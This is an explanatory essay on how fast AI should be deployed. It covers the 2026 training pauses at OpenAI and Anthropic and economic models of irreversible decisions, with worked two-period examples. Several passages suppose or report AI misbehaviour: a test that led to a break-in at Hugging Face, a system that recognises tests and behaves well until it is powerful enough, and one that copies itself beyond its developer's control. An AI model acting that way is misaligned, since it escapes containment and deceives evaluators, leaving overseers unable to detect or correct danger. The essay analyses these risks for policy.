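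According to The Straits Times, OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident that led to the pause, and announced this on 23 October. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it had corrected the failure before resuming training.

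Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work on alignment and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

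This is useful evidence because the company acted before a failure forced it to, and despite pressure not to. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, and Amodei described the delays as costly. But the pause is partial, since smaller-scale research has continued, and six weeks is short compared with a four-month doubling time.

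Amodei doesn't present this as a step towards halting AI development. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes his view that stopping or pausing it altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

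Statements like this leave the company to judge when the evidence is strong enough. OpenAI made a similar one in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, promising to change its deployment plans significantly if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has complained that the company's later statement of principles inclines it to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

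The standard of proof matters because early warnings are usually ambiguous. A rule requiring OpenAI's staff to pause testing until they understood June's security alert might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have interrupted many harmless tests.

Amodei now argues that voluntary measures are not enough. He wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and to block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. A regulator with these powers could stop a company that wanted to continue, which nobody had to do in any of the 2026 pauses. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human intelligence.

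## How fast should deployment go when some errors cannot be undone?

A developer or regulator who is free to stop still has to decide how long to wait before each step. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s: when to take an action that nobody can reverse. They found that waiting has a value of its own, but only if people learn about the danger in the meantime. This supports slow deployment of AI if researchers can discover its dangers without deploying it. If only deployment reveals them, it favours going ahead, preferably with a small trial first, unless even a small trial could do the full harm.

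### Keeping an option open

Suppose a government wants to build a road through an old forest. It doesn't know how much people will value the forest in 20 years, so it averages the possibilities and builds if the road's benefits are greater. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that this method favours the irreversible choice too often, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. It ignores the fact that a government that waits can still build the road later, but can't get the old forest back once it has built. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

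Economists call the missing amount *quasi-option value*, the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, this value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A government that will learn nothing new by next year therefore gains nothing by keeping the option open.

Acting now gives up quasi-option value, but the benefits may still outweigh that loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible action. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

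### An example over two periods

Imagine a new technology that has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it gains 10 units of value in each period of use. If it is dangerous, it loses 50 units in each period. There are only two periods, and a unit is worth the same in both. Full use for one period always reveals whether the technology is safe.

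Society can deploy the technology now or wait one period. It can also run a pilot at one-tenth of full scale and deploy fully in the second period only if the technology proves safe. Nobody can withdraw the pilot, so if the technology is dangerous, the pilot keeps doing harm.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, withdrawal possible | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 13 |
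| Deploy now, withdrawal impossible | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 8 |
| Wait, and research reveals the danger | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Wait, but only use reveals the danger | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 4 |
| Pilot, harm shrinks with scale | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Pilot, harm full-sized at any scale | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | −0.1 |

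If society can withdraw the technology, it should deploy at once. Deploying at once has a value of 13, compared with 9 for waiting, even if the research is perfect. A search company testing a new ranking rule is usually in this position, since it can restore the old rule the next day.

If withdrawal is impossible, waiting for research (9) is slightly better than deploying now (8). The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with research minus the value of waiting without it, or 9 − 4 = 5. This equals 0.1 × 50, the expected loss that society avoids by waiting for research. If research can't reveal the danger, society gives up a period of gains and then faces the same risk.

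A pilot is the best choice when only use reveals the danger and harm shrinks with scale. A pilot at a tenth of full scale is worth 8.9, almost as much as perfect research, because it puts only a tenth as much at risk. Under these assumptions, a pilot of size s, where 1 is full scale, is worth 9 − s, so a smaller pilot is better as long as it still reveals the danger.

If even a small deployment can cause the full harm, the pilot is the worst choice in the table, because it carries the full risk in the first period for a tenth of the gain. That leaves society to choose between full deployment and none. Full deployment is worth 8 when the possible loss is 50. If the loss were more than 90 in each period, the total would be negative, and society would do better never to deploy.

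Waiting for perfect research would still be worth 9 whether the loss was 90 or a million, because society would never deploy a dangerous version. If the research misses one danger in 100, waiting for it is worth 8.95 when the loss is 50. But when the loss is 10,000, deploying after a clean result is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = −1. Society therefore needs more reliable research before it deploys a system whose failure could do more damage.

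### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors that had adopted it would then try to switch back, but some would fail.

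Their main result depends on three assumptions:

- The harm falls only in sectors that use the technology.
- The harm grows as the technology becomes more capable.
- People learn from the passage of time, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society can safely extend the technology to sectors where it could do more damage.

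In one numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the harm in each sector is one to five times what it produces with the technology. Output grows 2.6 percent a year under the new technology and 2 percent under the old one. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years.

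If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The rollout should be slower because the potential harm also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little by comparison when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Under the formula, society should begin using the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but should take longer to extend it to the most dangerous sectors. The result reverses if the harm is small enough that a sector would still produce more than it destroyed. In that case, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

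Without regulation, companies would adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on its use in each sector could correct this. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors decide for themselves whether to use the technology and ban it in high-risk ones until the danger looked small enough. For example, a government might let shops use AI to write advertisements but ban it from the controls of power stations.

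Acemoglu and Lensman chose their numbers to illustrate the model and warn that nobody knows the true values, so the figures of 40 and 60 years aren't forecasts or recommendations. The way people learn in the model also suits AI poorly. The model assumes that a technology either will or won't cause a disaster, and that quiet years are evidence that it won't. But AI companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a year without a disaster from today's systems is weaker evidence about the systems that will exist in five years.

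### When only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans accepts much of this reasoning but makes a different assumption about how people learn that a technology is dangerous. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) uses a two-period model in which people can discover the danger only by using the technology. The more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the danger before the second. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with "lab learning", his name for how people learn in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

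The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the technology in the earlier example has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and society can withdraw it. Using it for one period loses 2 on average, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. But the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because society continues only if the technology is safe. The total is 6, so deploying at a loss is worthwhile for the information it provides. If research could supply the same information, society would wait and gain 8 instead of 6.

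Gans compares the best level of adoption in the first period with the best level if nobody could learn anything. He calls a planner optimistic if one period of use would be beneficial on average, and pessimistic if it would be harmful.

| How people learn | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only through use | Faster adoption | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
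| Through research | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The case for speed is therefore strongest when people can learn only by using the technology and can withdraw it if it proves harmful. If they can't withdraw it, an optimist has a reason to deploy it at less than full scale. A pessimist who would otherwise refuse it may have a reason to try it at partial scale, but only if the pessimism is slight. In the example, if the chance of detecting danger equals the share of full scale in use, an irreversible trial at half scale is worth about 1.8 when the chance of danger is 17 percent. When the chance of danger is 20 percent, no irreversible trial is worth making.

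The link between scale and detection also makes small pilots less valuable. A trial at one-tenth scale would find a danger only 10 percent of the time. If society deployed fully whenever the pilot found nothing, the pilot in the original example would be worth 4.85 instead of 8.9. The best first step would be deployment at 90 percent of full scale, worth 8.05. Assuming this link seems too pessimistic for faults that appear after a few hundred uses, but it may be realistic for harms that emerge only when most of society has changed its behaviour.

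Fisher and Hanemann addressed a similar disagreement in environmental economics in 1985. Another economist had argued that the case for preservation changes if only development produces information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed, but replied that the decision then depends on two factual questions, whether development is really the only way to learn and how much of it is necessary. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study a forest's plants for medicinal uses where they grow, without anyone cutting the forest down.

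Both models are still in use. Two papers from 2026, *Technology Speed Limits* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cite them. The second is about how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be.

### Can people learn about the danger without deploying AI?

How fast deployment should go depends on the kind of danger. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, from Economic Policy, lists Gans's examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use, including misinformation, disruption to education and job losses. A laboratory can measure whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not how schools will set homework ten years after every pupil has a chatbot. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for products such as medicines, which have similar effects in trials and in ordinary use.

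Testing without public release is both possible and necessary for many of the dangers that worry critics most. Before selling a model, a company can test whether it can break into computers or explain how to make a virus, and researchers can examine its internal workings for hidden aims. If these methods are reliable, advanced AI fits Acemoglu and Lensman's model better than Gans's, and waiting has a high value.

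However, neither model accounts for the danger of research itself. A test, not a product release, caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose that in the two-period example, a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of escaping during research and doing its full harm in both periods. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, which reduces the value of waiting from 9 to 8, the same as the value of immediate deployment. Better containment of tests therefore strengthens the case for delaying release.

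A delay is also worth little if nobody uses it to learn. In the example, a delay of the same length is worth 9 if research gets done and 4 if it doesn't. A six-month pause in which safety researchers had access to the most capable models and enough computing power to study them could be worth much more than a two-year pause without either.

If an AI system can recognise tests and also behaves well in ordinary use until it has enough power, neither research nor a pilot will reveal the danger in time. Society would then have to rely on theory and indirect evidence to decide whether to deploy it, because a little more use would not settle the question.

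### Does harm shrink with the size of the trial?

Gans assumes that harm is proportional to adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm stays within the sectors using the technology. Both assumptions fit harms such as bad medical advice or lost jobs.

Gradual adoption might lose much of its purpose for a system that could help one user start a pandemic, or one that could copy itself beyond its developer's control. The first sector to adopt such a system might bring most of the risk with it, in which case adding the remaining sectors would increase the benefits but hardly the danger. The better policy would then be to wait until the danger was very small and then adopt widely, or not to adopt at all.

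The models were not built for catastrophes. Acemoglu and Lensman include existential risk when they choose the 20 percent figure, but they note that subtracting harm from output, as their model does, may not suit it. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as job losses from automation, and says that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems with more general intelligence. His argument for faster adoption is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who wants to delay chatbots because they might disrupt schools, but it has little force against someone who fears a loss of control. In that case, the event that people were supposed to learn from might be the disaster itself.

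In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse. He still opposes a pause and recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can limit the damage. Such an experiment corresponds to the pilot worth 8.9. His advice is good wherever a small experiment can do only a little harm, but its value depends on how well the experiment reveals that harm.

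### Paying for the ability to withdraw

People can partly choose whether a deployment is reversible, which the example has so far treated as fixed. Deploying now is worth 13 if society can withdraw the technology. If it can't, its best choice is to wait for research, which is worth 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4 for the ability to withdraw. If research couldn't reveal the danger and no pilot were possible, the best choice without that ability would be to deploy now, which is worth 8, and the limit would rise to 5. To keep the ability to withdraw, a bank could retain enough trained staff to approve payments without AI, and a company could run a model on its own computers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights.

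Gans also wants public funding for AI designs that the market is neglecting. If every company builds AI in the same way and a serious flaw appears, people may have nothing safer to switch to. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue more broadly that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open, partly because technology often changes faster than laws can.

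The choice between punishing harm afterwards and restricting the technology beforehand also depends on whether the harm can be undone. In other work, Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially legal liability, do better than prior restrictions in many situations. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and courts can't award compensation if the disaster destroys them.

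### The danger of refusing trials

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that too much caution makes people less safe. He objected to what he called "trial without error", the demand that people prove an activity harmless before anyone tries it. Much useful knowledge comes only from trying things, so a society that refuses all trials can't learn which ones would have helped, and it continues to suffer from existing hazards.

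Suppose the technology in the example would also cure a disease that otherwise does society 1 unit of harm per period, and that the cure works even if the technology is dangerous in other ways. Waiting for research would then be worth 9 − 1 − 0.1 = 7.9, because the disease continues through the first period, and through the second if society rejects the technology. Deploying now would still be worth 8, which makes it the better choice. A small existing hazard can reverse the decision when the two options are this close in value.

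Wildavsky also thought that economic growth makes people safer. A review of his book from the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, summarises his evidence that people in richer societies live longer and suffer fewer injuries at work. A rule that prevents one accident but makes a country much poorer could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents. In a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the highest risk of all.

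Wildavsky contrasted two safety strategies. *Anticipation* means preventing a danger before it appears, and *resilience* means coping with it afterwards, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. He preferred resilience in most cases because people are bad at predicting which dangers will be real, and money spent on preventing the wrong one isn't available for anything else.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions, but Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, describes them as depending on what people know, not on whether harm can be reversed. Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he recommended relying more on resilience. By that standard, the uncertainty about advanced AI counts against strict prior controls, even though the worst outcome might be permanent.

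This standard has a weakness, because resilience requires survivors who are able to respond. Wildavsky's own reasons for favouring trials suggest a limit. He wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", and he held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. When a company fails after launching a bad product, for example, the market survives and other companies learn from the mistake. The argument doesn't cover a trial that puts the whole system at risk, because no larger system would remain to benefit from the lesson.

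Short also objects that the parts may fail together. A backup protects a system only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the part it replaces, and in closely connected technologies it often does. If one AI model ran the payments of a thousand banks, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day, so the deployment would be one large trial rather than a thousand small ones.

Wildavsky inferred from the overall rise in safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that some of this improvement came from scientific research and government monitoring of public health, which are partly forms of anticipation. He adds that Wildavsky paid too little attention to who bears the losses. People who might die in someone else's experiment may not accept that risk just because society will be safer on average, and most AI trials are run without asking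 them.
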